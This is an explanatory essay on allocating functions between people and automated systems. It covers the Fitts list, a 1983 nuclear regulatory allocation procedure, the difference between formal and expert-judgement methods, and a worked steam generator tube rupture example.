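# Formal and expert-judgement methods for allocating functions between people and automated systems

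## What does it mean to allocate a function, and when is a method formal?

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers decide what people will do, what machines will do and what the two will do together. It belongs to human factors engineering, the discipline of fitting equipment and jobs to human abilities, and it comes up wherever people run complicated machinery, such as in cockpits, factories and power stations. Its best-known early tool is the Fitts list, a 1951 comparison of what people and machines each do better. Engineers have since added step-by-step procedures, scales of automation and mathematical models. They still disagree about how much of the decision a formula could settle, partly because they mean different things by "formal".

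### Functions, tasks and allocations

A function is something a system must accomplish, stated without saying who or what does it. Cooling a reactor core is a function, but "the operator opens the relief valve" is not, because it already assigns the work to a person.

Much of the vocabulary for allocating functions comes from nuclear power, because its regulators expect designers to explain their allocations in writing. NUREG-0711 (2012), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing the human side of plant designs, arranges functions in a hierarchy. The goal of ensuring safety is at the top, followed by functions such as removing heat from the reactor, the processes that achieve them, plant systems, and single components such as a valve. Descriptions lower in the hierarchy specify more of the solution. In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*,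 a study for the same regulator, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) concede that nobody can write a purely functional statement without implying some hardware. A purely functional description is therefore an ideal, and real allocations start from functions that already partly imply particular equipment.

A task is more concrete than a function. The NRC defines a task as a group of related activities with a common objective. In its sequence, designers first allocate a function to people, then work out which tasks those people must perform. Writers on robotics also use "task" for work done by robots, so the word alone doesn't show that a person is doing the work.

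The NRC defines function allocation as assigning responsibility for functions to personnel, to automation or to a combination of the two. The international standard for nuclear control rooms, which BSI publishes in Britain, uses the term "functional analysis and assignment" for the same activity. Pulliam and colleagues separate function allocation from interface design and from job design, which divides human work among particular posts. For example, deciding that operators will close a valve does not determine which operator does it or what the switch looks like.

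Allocating functions is also unavoidable. The hardware determines which control actions happen automatically and which need a person, so a design team allocates functions even if it never discusses how. In 1983, Pulliam and colleagues thought this was what usually happened, and complained that designers who did consider automation tended to automate whatever was easy.

Many allocations combine human and automatic work. Automation may handle some aspects of a function while people handle the rest, take over only when an operator directs it to, or run alone except in specified circumstances that call for manual action. These arrangements fall on a scale of levels of automation, which runs from fully manual to fully automatic. Even at the automatic end, people keep some tasks, and the NRC asks designers to account for monitoring the automation, detecting its failures and taking manual control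 when it breaks down. It also asks them to consider all the functions allocated to an operator together, because each allocation may be reasonable on its own while the whole job is too much for anyone to do.

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), by NRC staff, extends function allocation beyond people and automated systems. Some newer reactor designs rely on gravity or natural circulation to keep the fuel cool. These designs in effect allocate cooling to physical processes, since neither an operator nor a controller performs it.

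### Allocations that change

Designers fix a static allocation before the system runs, whereas a dynamic allocation changes during operation. The NRC staff describe a dynamic allocation for an assembly job that a person shares with a robot. An algorithm estimates how demanding the tasks are and sets the starting split. The system then tracks the person's completion times and errors. If the person slows down or makes too many mistakes, the robot takes on more tasks until the person's performance recovers, and then the split returns to its starting point.

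The same authors hold that effective dynamic reallocation requires a quantitative approach. That seems right when the machine initiates the change, since software needs some threshold to act on, but too strong when the person does. A pilot who switches off the autopilot, for example, has changed the allocation without consulting a number.

A static allocation can be revised many times during design and still stay fixed once the plant is running. Pulliam and colleagues describe design as repeated cycles of hypothesis and test, in which the team proposes equipment, a division of control and a human organisation, looks for conflicts among them, and tries again. The NRC wants the analysis kept current until the plant is decommissioned, so that engineers can consult it whenever they make modifications. Both the *AP1000 Design Control Document* and the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, licensing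 documents for two large reactor designs, allow for changing allocations in response to operating experience and further analysis. Any method for allocating functions therefore has to be practical to repeat.

### Two questions inside the word "formal"

Arguments about formal allocation tend to treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether the inputs were measured or estimated by experts. The second is whether a fixed rule combines the inputs or a person weighs them.

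In psychology, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares two ways of combining a given set of data about a case, informal human judgement and a mechanical procedure. It counts any procedure as mechanical if its results are exactly reproducible, even if the results are poor. Similarly, a formal method of allocation combines stated inputs by a fixed rule, so the same inputs always give the same allocation. In expert judgement, qualified people weigh the considerations without such a rule.

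Since either kind of input can go with either kind of combination, there are four cases. Suppose a plant needs some action within seconds of a pump trip (a sudden automatic stop), and designers are deciding whether to automate it. The NRC uses this situation as an example of a function that probably should go to automation, because operators are unlikely to notice the trip and respond in time. Four invented teams could approach the decision like this:

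| | A fixed rule combines the inputs | People combine the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured inputs | Engineers time crews in a simulator and automate the action if any crew misses the deadline | A design team looks at the same timings, discusses them alongside cost and reliability, and decides |
| Judged inputs | Experts score the action on a sheet, and the team automates it if the total passes a threshold | Experienced operators and engineers talk the action through and decide |

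The scoring sheet causes most of the confusion. Suppose experts rate an action from 1 to 5 on the need for speed, the need for precision and the burden on the crew, and the rule is to automate it when the three ratings sum to more than 10. One panel gives 5, 4 and 3, which total 12, so the action is automated. A second panel gives 3, 3 and 3, which total 9, so the action stays with the operator. The panels used the same formal method but reached opposite allocations because their ratings differed. A formal method guarantees the same allocation only when the inputs are the same.

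Grove and Meehl describe a real method of this type, a scale that Wittman built in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 variables were close to plain fact, such as the duration of the illness, and others were highly interpretive judgements about character. Wittman also set the weights by judgement, based on the importance that earlier studies had given each variable. But once the ratings and weights were set, the arithmetic left no room for discretion.

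Measured inputs don't remove the expert either. For an Illinois study of parole in 1928, the sociologist Burgess took 21 objective factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each prisoner's case. Expert opinion had decided beforehand which factors counted as favourable. Three prison psychiatrists, who had access to the same 21 factors, made their own predictions in their heads. That put similar information through both columns of the table, and it shows that the person whom a formula replaces at the moment of decision may still have had a hand in writing the formula. (Prediction is an easier setting than design, of course. A parole board eventually learns who reoffended, while a design team rarely sees how the allocation it rejected would have turned out.)

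Real allocation methods don't always fit in one cell. The assembly robot comes close to the top left, with timed performance and a programmed response. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop that is harder to place, held for a control-system upgrade at an existing U.S. nuclear plant. The workshop used standard questionnaires on workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next), along with expert observation and a discussion after each scenario. The questionnaires produce numbers, but each number is a person's rating of their own experience, which is hardly measurement in the sense that timing with a stopwatch is. In the discussions, people also combined at least some of the evidence themselves.

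The procedure from Pulliam and colleagues is even harder to classify. It takes designers through an ordered series of questions, beginning with whether automation is mandatory. They call the underlying model reproducible, but also state that the actual decisions at each point "remain judgmental". On the definition used here, the procedure is structured expert judgement, although its flowchart resembles an algorithm, because it fixes the order of the questions but gives no fixed rule for answering them. The same study also proposes a numerical score for the "goodness" of an allocation, so one method can have more formal and less formal parts.

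The usual labels don't show these differences. The NRC staff sort the methods in their review into qualitative, quantitative and mixed, categories that mostly reflect the kind of data involved. But a team can have excellent data without a rule for turning it into an allocation, or can apply a strict rule to nothing but opinions. We therefore can't tell from the label "quantitative" whether two teams with the same data would reach the same allocation.

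### A tube rupture in a nuclear plant

A steam generator tube rupture is a good test case because existing plants already divide the response between people and machines, and whether to change that division is an open question.

In a pressurised-water reactor, high-pressure water carries heat from the core through thousands of thin metal tubes in a steam generator. Outside the tubes, a separate supply of water at lower pressure boils into the steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive reactor coolant leaks into the steam side, where relief valves can release it to the atmosphere. A tube broke at Palo Verde Unit 2 in Arizona on 14 March 1993, while the reactor was at 98 per cent power. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993) puts the initial leak at about 910 litres (240 gallons) a minute.

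The first responses are normally automatic. The reactor trips, meaning control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. If the automatic trip fails, an operator trips the reactor by hand, so for this function the person is the machine's backup. As coolant pressure falls, safety injection also starts, pumping water into the reactor system to replace what is leaking out. Neither response closes the hole, and safety injection can make matters worse by overfilling the damaged generator if it runs too long.

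Isolating that generator falls to the crew. The procedure at the Ginna plant in New York State, Rochester Gas and Electric's *Steam Generator Tube Rupture* (2003), covers a plant with two steam generators. In outline, the operators:

1. Identify the ruptured generator, from an unexpected rise in its water level, a high reading on its steam-line radiation monitor, or reports from staff who take readings and samples elsewhere in the plant.
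2. Set its atmospheric relief valve to control automatically at 1,050 psi and check that it is closed, shut off the steam it supplies to a turbine-driven feedwater pump, and check that its blowdown line, a drain, is closed.
3. Close its main steam isolation valve, which cuts it off from the turbine.
4. Stop feeding it water once its level is above 5 per cent on the narrow-range gauge, or 25 per cent if conditions inside the containment building are bad.
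5. Confirm that the isolation has worked and that pressure in the generator is above 300 psi.

Plant staff call the generator with the broken tube "ruptured" and reserve "faulted" for one with a break on the steam side. The NRC staff's account of the same event calls the generator with the broken tube "faulted", which can mislead someone reading both plant and NRC accounts.

The leak continues after isolation. To stop it, the crew must cool the reactor by releasing steam from the intact generator, lower the reactor's pressure to reduce the flow through the break, and then shut off safety injection. The NRC staff point out that natural circulation can keep water moving over the fuel without anyone controlling it, but at Ginna the operators still control the cooldown to reach a target temperature that depends on the pressure in the ruptured generator.

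One reason to consider automating the isolation is the time operators need to do it. Safety analyses traditionally assumed that they could diagnose the rupture and isolate the generator within thirty minutes, but the crew at Ginna appeared to need longer than that to stop the leak after a tube rupture in January 1982. Another reason is that the steps are mostly written down in advance. The NRC staff suggest that automation could take them over dynamically while the operator concentrates on higher-level decisions.

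However, the written steps contain awkward exceptions. If the turbine-driven pump is the only source of feedwater, one generator must keep supplying it with steam. If the main steam isolation valve on the ruptured generator won't close, the crew closes the valve on the intact generator and works through a list of other valves. Isolating the wrong generator would be a serious mistake, because at least one must stay available to cool the reactor. Some of the evidence about which one has ruptured may be a spoken report from a colleague with a radiation meter.

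A design team could leave isolation manual, as it largely is at Ginna. It could make isolation automatic, with software that reads the level and radiation signals, picks the generator and closes the valves. Or it could divide the function between the operator and the automation. For instance, the operator could identify the generator and the automation carry out the valve sequence, or the automation could propose an isolation and wait for the operator's consent.

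## Can functions be divided by listing what people and machines do better?

One way to choose among these arrangements for a tube rupture is to ask whether people or machines would do each part better. If people are better at working out which generator has the broken tube, and machines are better at closing valves in a fixed order, it seems to follow that people should do the first and machines the second. The Fitts list makes such comparisons for functions in general. It comes from a plan for air traffic research, and Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious about it than many of the engineers who later used it.

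### How the list came about

In December 1949 Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, discussed a possible project with Morris Viteles, who chaired the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology, and Dean Brimhall of the Civil Aeronautics Administration. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning future air traffic equipment, paid for the project. Ten psychologists met at intervals during the summer of 1950 and wrote a first draft over ten days in late August. More than twenty-five other specialists then suggested changes. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) presents the result as the considered judgement of its ten authors, with help from these critics. So the list began as the psychologists' expert judgement, backed by experiments where they knew of any.

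Their job was to recommend research, and which research was worth funding depended on what people would be doing in the air traffic system of the future. The authors sketched four possibilities:

1. The system is fully automatic.
2. The system is automatic, with people monitoring it.
3. Machines do most of the work, but people perform certain critical functions.
4. People stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them.

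To choose among these, the authors wanted general answers about what people do better than machines and vice versa. They admitted that some of their answers were "little better than informed opinions".

| Who was better in 1951 | Ability | Support that the authors gave |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People recognise their own car from different angles, in different light and under different amounts of dust |
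| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | People try many solutions to a problem, but a machine tries only those its designer planned |
| People | Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | People connect what they remember with what they already know, and can recall it years later |
| People | Reasoning inductively, from observations to a general principle | Einstein's original idea for his theory was an induction, and nobody had built a machine that could make one |
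| People | Exercising judgement | An experienced controller can handle an emergency that isn't quite like any earlier one |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft by instruments |
| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine work | Machines make fewer errors and don't get bored |
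| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | People find it hard to clear their short-term memory |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | A machine can examine every deduction from a set of rules, once a person has supplied the rules |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | People can work on only one demanding problem at a time |

Fitts and colleagues gave a slightly different version in their opening summary. It lists speed and power separately, for a total of twelve items, and has "memory" in place of judgement. In the chapter itself, they attribute judgement largely to long-term memory, which is already on the list. The items therefore overlap, so a designer would learn very little by counting how many favour each side.

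### What the authors warned about

Fitts and colleagues limited every statement to "present-day machines" because they couldn't foresee what engineers would build later. They called their comparisons of people and machines a starting point. Their first research recommendation was to find principles for dividing work between the two, on the grounds that few existed.

They warned most firmly against having people monitor machines, because people become bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who has to take over in an emergency also needs to understand the current traffic and how it has moved in the last short while, which is hard for someone who has only been watching. They suggested having machines monitor people instead. For example, equipment could make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

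Viteles wrote in his foreword that he expected some readers to dispute this. The authors treated the weakness of human monitors as a hypothesis that needed testing, perhaps by surveying power plants and military lookout posts. That hypothesis isn't among the list's eleven statements, so a designer who has seen only the list will have missed it.

They also named several considerations that a comparison of abilities leaves out. Pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose some of their skill at flying by hand. Automatic equipment needs maintenance and calibration, and people make mistakes in that work too. Training costs money, and controllers reported that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job. Human work should be active and interesting, partly because activity keeps people alert. They also suggested that for any fixed budget there is probably one combination of people and machines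 that works best, but they did not try to calculate it.

### Are people and machines comparable?

By the early 1960s, human factors specialists were complaining that a decade of work had produced no adequate method for allocating functions. In 1963, Jordan argued that the lists had failed because people and machines are complementary rather than comparable. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote him as accepting that the facts in every version of the list were correct; he objected to how designers used them.

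According to this argument, a designer comparing a person with a machine needs terms that apply to both, such as speed, force or error rate. Engineers specify machines in these terms, so once someone has described a job completely in them, engineers can in principle build a machine that does it better than a person. The comparison therefore tends to remove the person from the system, whatever the designer intended.

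Jordan preferred to start from the observation that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. De Winter and Dodou reply that this is just a shorter Fitts list. That seems fair, but Jordan's version leads to different design questions. In the tube rupture, a designer who sees people and machines as complementary would ask how the operator could notice that the software had picked the wrong generator, which a designer who only compares abilities has no reason to ask.

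Fitts had pointed out the same difficulty in a 1962 article, a year before Jordan's. He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a machine that did at least as well. If nobody could build the machine, that would only show how much psychologists still didn't know. He also described making a list as a trap he had fallen into, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

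De Winter and Dodou think the paradox is fallacious, because the 1951 report explicitly credited people with abilities that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. That answers the charge that the list treats people as machines, but if Fitts was right in 1962, abilities should still leave the human column as psychologists come to understand them.

Some later critics went further than Jordan. Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected all such lists because they rely on the substitution assumption, which holds that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of complementarity and teamwork give no guidance on whether to automate a given function. This is a real weakness, since someone still has to decide, for example, whether a person or a machine will close a valve.

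### From general comparisons to a particular design

Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the 1951 report, was arguing by 1965 that general comparisons between people and machines mislead in particular designs. For instance, machines respond faster than people, but that is not a good reason to automate a large valve that takes a minute to close. Software might give the order a second sooner than an operator would, and that second would hardly matter.

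De Winter and Dodou cite several critics, including Chapanis, who noted that the list leaves out factors such as safety, cost, maintenance, fatigue, job satisfaction and the connections between functions. The list also does not cover work that people and machines do equally well, or that both do badly.

Even a designer who cared only about performance would face two practical problems. The first is that the list doesn't weight its items. Suppose software is faster at spotting that two aircraft will pass too close together, while a controller is better at judging whether one of them is about to turn. Someone has to decide how much speed matters compared with judgement, but the list gives no basis for that decision and doesn't show how large each advantage is.

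The other problem is that most interesting functions need abilities from both columns. Isolating a ruptured steam generator takes pattern recognition and judgement to identify the generator, then a routine sequence of valve operations. Giving the first part to the operator and the second to automation would fit each part into one column, but the operator would also have to tell the automation which generator to isolate and then check that it has done so. If the main steam isolation valve sticks open, the sequence is no longer routine, and someone who has been following it needs to step in.

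According to an article from HFES, the U.S. professional society for human factors, people generally perform their functions best when machines help them sense, process and display information. Assigning a function to a person therefore leaves open how much of the work a machine should do.

Designers who read the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. This rule would count as a formal method for functions that need only one ability, but for almost any other function, two teams could agree on all eleven statements and still reach opposite allocations.

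### The list as a scientific theory

De Winter and Dodou wanted to explain why engineers kept citing the list despite all this criticism. Their answer is that it works well as a scientific theory. They judged it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for assessing models:

| Criterion | What it requires | Their case for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Plausible assumptions | Better performance is the main reason for automating, though not the only one |
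| Explanatory adequacy | An explanation that is reasonable and fits existing knowledge | The statements don't contradict each other, and they draw on what psychologists knew about human limits |
| Interpretability | Parts that make sense and are easy to understand | The list has no complex equations or interconnected functions |
| Simplicity | The least complex account of the phenomenon | The only simpler versions they found were shortened forms of the same list |
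| Descriptive adequacy | A good description of observed data | In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly do the routine work, while people diagnose and plan |
| Generalisability | Good predictions about new cases | The list covers physical and mental functions, and sixty years later people still handled the bigger picture in highly automated systems |

The case for the list is strongest on interpretability and simplicity, which probably explain much of its popularity. The case for its descriptive adequacy is weaker. De Winter and Dodou support it with general remarks by other researchers, not a count of real allocations. The list also partly matched existing practice from the start, because Fitts and colleagues had observed that machines excel at the kinds of work society had already handed over to them. Some designers may also have followed the list, since a 1997 review cited by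 De Winter and Dodou found that it was still the most widely used allocation technique. Allocations made by following the list can't give it much independent support.

They concede that by 2011 computers could beat people at face recognition and lip-reading under some conditions, and that perhaps not all eleven statements were still valid. They still argue that the statements generalise, because people kept the supervisory role. But an airline might keep pilots because the law requires them or passengers want them there, so the role by itself doesn't show that pilots are better at the work.

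Even if the list passes all six tests, engineers can't necessarily use it to allocate functions, and de Winter and Dodou don't claim that they can. They treat the list as a way to explain or predict allocations that designers have already made, and explicitly not as a guide to engineering decisions. Such a theory can be right about the general pattern and still not help in a hard case. Knowing that engineers usually automate routine valve sequences doesn't settle whether Ginna should automate this one, with all its exceptions. The list is more useful as a first screen, because it indicates whether people or machines are better at each ability, whereas many flow charts only name the relevant variables.

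### Do people think machines have overtaken them?

A common complaint is that the list is out of date. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) examined whether people thought so by asking 249 engineering master's students whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans for each of the eleven statements. The students answered with an electronic voting system, and another 2,948 people from 103 countries answered the same questions through a crowdsourcing service.

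The respondents considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which had been credited to people in 1951. They did not reverse the 1951 view on improvisation, inductive reasoning or judgement.

These results are opinions about ability, and the study didn't test people against machines. A respondent who thinks of a telescope and one who thinks of a phone camera may answer the detection question differently, and both could be right. De Winter and Hancock add that Fitts and colleagues had anticipated some of the apparent disagreements in 1951, noting, for example, that engineers can design machines to detect wavelengths that people can't see or hear. The survey is decent evidence that the list no longer matches what people believe about machines, but a designer would need performance data to allocate functions.

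### The list and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

All five statements in the machine column still hold, mainly because conventional controllers and computers beat people at fast and forceful movement, routine repetition, temporary storage, calculation and doing many things at once. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, don't share all of these strengths. A model may spend half a minute reasoning about a problem, much longer than the disoriented pilots took to react. It can give two different answers to the same request. A user can clear a conversation, but developers find it hard to remove a particular fact that a model learned in training. Models can make mistakes in long calculations, although many can avoid them by running a program to do the arithmetic. Models keep the machine's advantage at doing many things at once, since a company can run many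 copies.

In the human column, the statement about detecting faint signals no longer holds, because instruments can now register single particles of light. AI had little to do with that change. The statement about long-term memory is also mostly out of date. Computers store far more than any person can, and language models can often find the relevant part from a vaguely worded question, though they sometimes state invented facts as fluently as real ones. The statement about perception no longer holds for many tasks. Software can recognise a car from different angles and in different light, an example used in the 1951 report, but it can still fail on scenes unlike those in its training data.

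Improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement are still disputed, but the reasons Fitts and colleagues gave for the first two no longer hold. They thought a machine would attempt only the solutions its designer had planned. AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools, can write a program, test it and try another approach when it fails, without anyone having listed the approaches in advance. It is still unclear whether they improvise as reliably as a skilled person, and whether they stay within the limits their designers intended. Machine learning is itself a form of induction, because it draws general patterns from examples. Researchers disagree about the much harder question of whether AI systems can match the best human scientists at forming new theories.

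In 1962, Fitts expected engineers to need a model of how people perform a function before they could build a machine to perform it. Machine learning also avoids this requirement. Developers supply examples and a training procedure instead, and often can't explain in detail how the resulting system works. An ability can therefore come off the list of things people do better before psychologists understand it. But designers may then have a system that does well in tests without anyone knowing where it will fail.

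Judgement is the hardest of the three to settle. Statistical formulas competed with expert judgement long before language models, as in the 1928 parole study, but on kinds of case that recurred often. The 1951 report's claim about judgement concerned a controller facing an emergency that matched no earlier one, and such emergencies are too rare to measure well how either the controller or the software performs. Two experienced engineers could watch the same AI system work for a year and reasonably disagree about whether to trust its judgement in a tube rupture.

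"Machines" is now too broad a category to compare with people. It includes both a simple valve controller, which is fast and consistent but can't improvise, and a language model, which can improvise but may be slow and inconsistent. Engineers who connect the two must decide which one controls the valve. If software eventually takes over diagnosis as well, following the list literally would leave operators with little to do except monitor the software. Fitts and colleagues considered monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert.

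## How does a structured expert-judgement procedure reach an allocation?

A structured procedure leaves the decision with experts but sets out what they must consider, in what order, and what they must write down. Pulliam and colleagues' 1983 procedure for the U.S. nuclear regulator has nineteen steps for proposing an allocation and six tests for checking it. Designers who follow it compare people with machines, as users of the Fitts list do. They also consider what the law requires, whether operators would have enough to do, and whether they would still understand the plant once machines ran more of it.

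Most of the team worked for BioTechnology, a Virginia company that had already looked for a method to copy. *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, by Price and Pulliam, describes the company's study for the Department of Defense, whose regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in design. The company reviewed the research literature and the histories of recent military purchases, but found no system whose designers had allocated functions systematically throughout.

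### Why the decision stays with experts

Pulliam and colleagues doubted that any simple rule could settle an allocation. Designers can't identify all the variables that affect how people and machines work together, and they have no practical way to measure many of those they can identify. Because the plant hasn't been built yet, even the engineering figures are partly predictions. Mathematical analysis supports some of those predictions, but there are few reliable equations for human performance.

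Designers also have to trade cost against safety, and safety against power production. Better measurements would help them estimate each option's cost and risk, but not decide how much money a given reduction in risk is worth. A team could settle that in advance by writing weights into a formula, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

Data were scarcest for mental work. Pulliam and colleagues distinguish work that an observer can see, such as typing or shovelling coal, from work that happens mostly in the operator's head. A control-room operator may study the instruments for several minutes, compare them with what happened earlier, predict what the plant will do next, and then briefly touch one switch. An observer can time the touch but can't tell from it what the operator considered or expected. Earlier allocation methods dealt with observable work, but the work of running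 a nuclear plant is mainly mental. Several of those methods also needed large sets of human performance data that nobody had compiled.

They expected the shortage of data to last many years. They also thought more data wouldn't be enough, because the variables interact in too many ways for any algorithm to handle. That second claim is more an assertion than a finding. The 1928 parole study suggests that a formula can leave out most of what matters and still be useful, since Burgess counted favourable factors and ignored how they interacted. But plant designers in 1983, unlike parole boards, had almost no record of how earlier decisions had turned out.

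On this account, experts rely mainly on their experience of similar technology. Pulliam and colleagues believed that all engineering design depends on such experience, more than designers like to admit. If so, a panel should work best when it is adapting a familiar control system and worst when the technology is new.

### Rating people and machines separately

Pulliam and colleagues point out that people and machines can both be good at a task, such as slowly sorting objects by size, or both be bad at it. A machine will therefore not necessarily do well at a task that people do badly. In the early days of aviation, for example, neither a pilot nor any machine could fly an aircraft safely.

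They therefore give each function two ratings, one for how well a person would perform it and one for how well a machine would. On a graph with human performance along the bottom and machine performance up the side, each function is a point. A diagonal line marks the functions that both would do equally well. They then divide the graph into regions, each with its own way of deciding:

| Expected performance | What the designers do |
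|---|---|
| Neither a person nor a machine would be acceptable | Redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |
| Only a machine would be acceptable | Automate it |
| Only a person would be acceptable | Give it to a person |
| Both would be acceptable, but the machine would be much better | Normally automate it |
| Both would be acceptable, but the person would be much better | Normally give it to a person |
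| Both would be acceptable, with little difference between them | Decide on other grounds, such as cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |

This improves on a list of what people and machines each do better, because it distinguishes performing better from performing well enough. A machine that outperforms a person may still be unsafe. Where both would do well, a small advantage on one side isn't a good reason to ignore cost or the crew's wishes.

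However, the graph has no numbers. Each rating combines many qualities that Pulliam and colleagues thought were hard to measure. Without scales, they couldn't say where the boundaries between the regions should fall. Designers have to decide which region a function belongs in before the graph can show them what to do with it, and that decision is usually the hard one. If someone supplied the two scales and fixed the boundaries, the graph would become a formal method. Even then, Pulliam and colleagues would let designers overrule it for reasons such as cost or legal restrictions.

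### The order of the questions

Before the panel allocates a function, engineers propose equipment for it in general terms and estimate what control that equipment will need. For example, they estimate how often someone or something must intervene, how quickly, and with what information. The panel then takes the functions one at a time. In a slightly condensed form, its questions are:

1. Is automation mandatory? The panel answers yes if the conditions would be dangerous for a person, if the work is beyond human ability, or if law or safety policy requires automation. It then checks whether engineers can build the automation on time, at a reasonable cost and with enough reliability. If they can't, the function goes back for redesign.
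2. Is human performance mandatory? A law or a labour agreement may require it, and people must keep control of basic matters such as whether the plant runs at all. The panel also answers yes if automation isn't feasible. It then checks whether a person could do the work.
3. What does the work demand? The panel looks for difficulties in eight areas: sensing, monitoring, processing information, interpreting it, storing and retrieving it, making decisions, responding and controlling. It concentrates on the critical demands, since people can easily meet most of the others.
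4. Is the function too large or too mixed to allocate as a whole? If so, the panel divides it into smaller functions and starts again with each.
5. Would automation be clearly better for the whole function? If not, would a person be?
6. If neither is clearly better, should machines do some parts of the work and people do others?
7. Should operators do some of the remaining work because they have time for it?
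8. Should the panel give operators some work that it had provisionally automated, so that they keep track of the plant?
9. If the function still has no allocation, what else might decide it? The panel can consider relative cost, consistency with earlier designs, available technology, and the preferences of the crew, managers or designers.

The seventh question comes from what Pulliam and colleagues call the utilitarian principle. The crew is already present and paid for, so it makes sense to use their time. But the panel should choose work that people and machines would both do well, and shouldn't give operators trivial or demeaning tasks just to keep them busy.

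The eighth question reflects a concern about the operator's mental model, the working picture of the plant that an operator uses to interpret the instruments and predict what will happen next. Operators have to keep this picture up to date when they make control decisions, but they can let it lapse when a machine makes the decisions, even if they have good displays. Fitts warned in 1951 about having people monitor machines, and this step gives designers a way to act on that warning.

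Pulliam and colleagues give an example of an automatic controller that works as its designers intended but hides a leak from the operator. The controller keeps the water in a reactor's pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure, at a set level. When a small leak begins, the controller replaces the lost water with reserve coolant, so the level looks normal and the operator doesn't notice. Eventually an alarm sounds and the operator tries to add water from the reserves, without realising that the controller has already used them up.

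After these questions, the panel specifies automatic help for work given to people, such as displays that simplify the data or controls that keep the plant stable if an operator fails to act. For work given to machines, it specifies how operators will follow what the automation is doing and how they can override it. The software should also detect when an operator intervenes, so that the two don't work against each other. Pulliam and colleagues make an exception for safety systems that operators can observe but not fully control. They treat these as also allocated to people, namely those who designed the system or set the policy behind it.

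The order of the questions affects the result. Suppose a function needs a faster response than any person can give, but a regulation requires a person to perform it. A panel taking the questions in order would automate the function at the first question and never ask whether a person must perform it, so the conflict would have to be caught in later checks. Pulliam and colleagues accept other sequences, as long as the panel completes every step.

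The last question covers cost, but the panel can also reject automation earlier as infeasible if it would be unreasonably expensive. The procedure also favours automation, since Pulliam and colleagues say their general aim is to have machines do as much of the plant's work as possible, except where people are better or need to stay in control. A team that valued skilled human work for its own sake could answer many of the same questions differently.

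### The panel and its records

The panel needs at least one engineer from the design team, one human factors specialist, and a chair who belongs to neither group. The chair should be an experienced engineering psychologist or someone with equivalent experience, although the head of the whole design project may take the role. Engineers explain the proposed equipment and how similar equipment has performed. Human factors specialists estimate what each decision would require of the crew, including the cost of training them.

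Pulliam and colleagues call operators' experience potentially the most useful source of information. They want experienced operators on the wider design team and available for consultation, but oddly, their minimum membership for the allocation panel doesn't include one.

The members discuss a function and try to agree, but the chair makes the final decision and doesn't have to follow the majority. This is because the panel may have to make several hundred decisions in each round of design, so it should spend only a few minutes on each and return to the doubtful ones later. Pulliam and colleagues argue that a team's consensus is more reliable than any one person's judgement. But whenever the panel fails to agree, the allocation depends on the judgement of one person, though a well-informed one.

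The records make up for some of this haste. The panel writes down its decision, its reasons and any important disagreement, and a full record also includes the alternatives it considered. Drawings can show that software controls a valve, but not why, or what else the designers considered. Without the reasons, engineers who change the plant ten years later may remove the condition that made an allocation safe. Records also give future panels some experience to draw on, which the nuclear industry often lacked because it threw away most of its early design documents.

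### Isolating a ruptured steam generator

This example goes through the questions with invented answers. A panel is allocating the task of isolating a steam generator with a broken tube, in a new plant similar to Ginna. Engineers have proposed valves that either an operator or software could close from the control room.

The panel first asks whether automation is mandatory. The control room is safe to work in, and the panel knows of no law or policy that requires automation. Whether operators can respond fast enough is harder to judge, given the Ginna crew's slow response in 1982. The panel judges that well-trained operators with better displays could isolate the generator within thirty minutes, but with little time to spare. Because this is a marginal case, the procedure leaves it for the later comparison of people and machines.

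The panel finds no law or labour agreement that requires a person to do the work, and the engineers think they could automate it. The work involves two rather different jobs. Identifying the ruptured generator mostly involves interpreting evidence and deciding, while closing the valves is mostly a fixed sequence, with some exceptions. The panel therefore splits the function in two and asks the questions again for each part.

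The panel clearly prefers automation for closing the valves, because software won't skip a step while the crew is busy with the rest of the emergency. Its members disagree about whether software should also identify the generator. The engineers point out that software could compare water levels and radiation readings within seconds. The human factors specialist worries about cases where the readings conflict, or where the best evidence is a phone call from a colleague with a radiation meter. Neither side persuades the other that its choice is clearly better for the whole job, so the chair divides it. Software will monitor the readings and suggest a generator, and the operator will weigh the evidence and decide.

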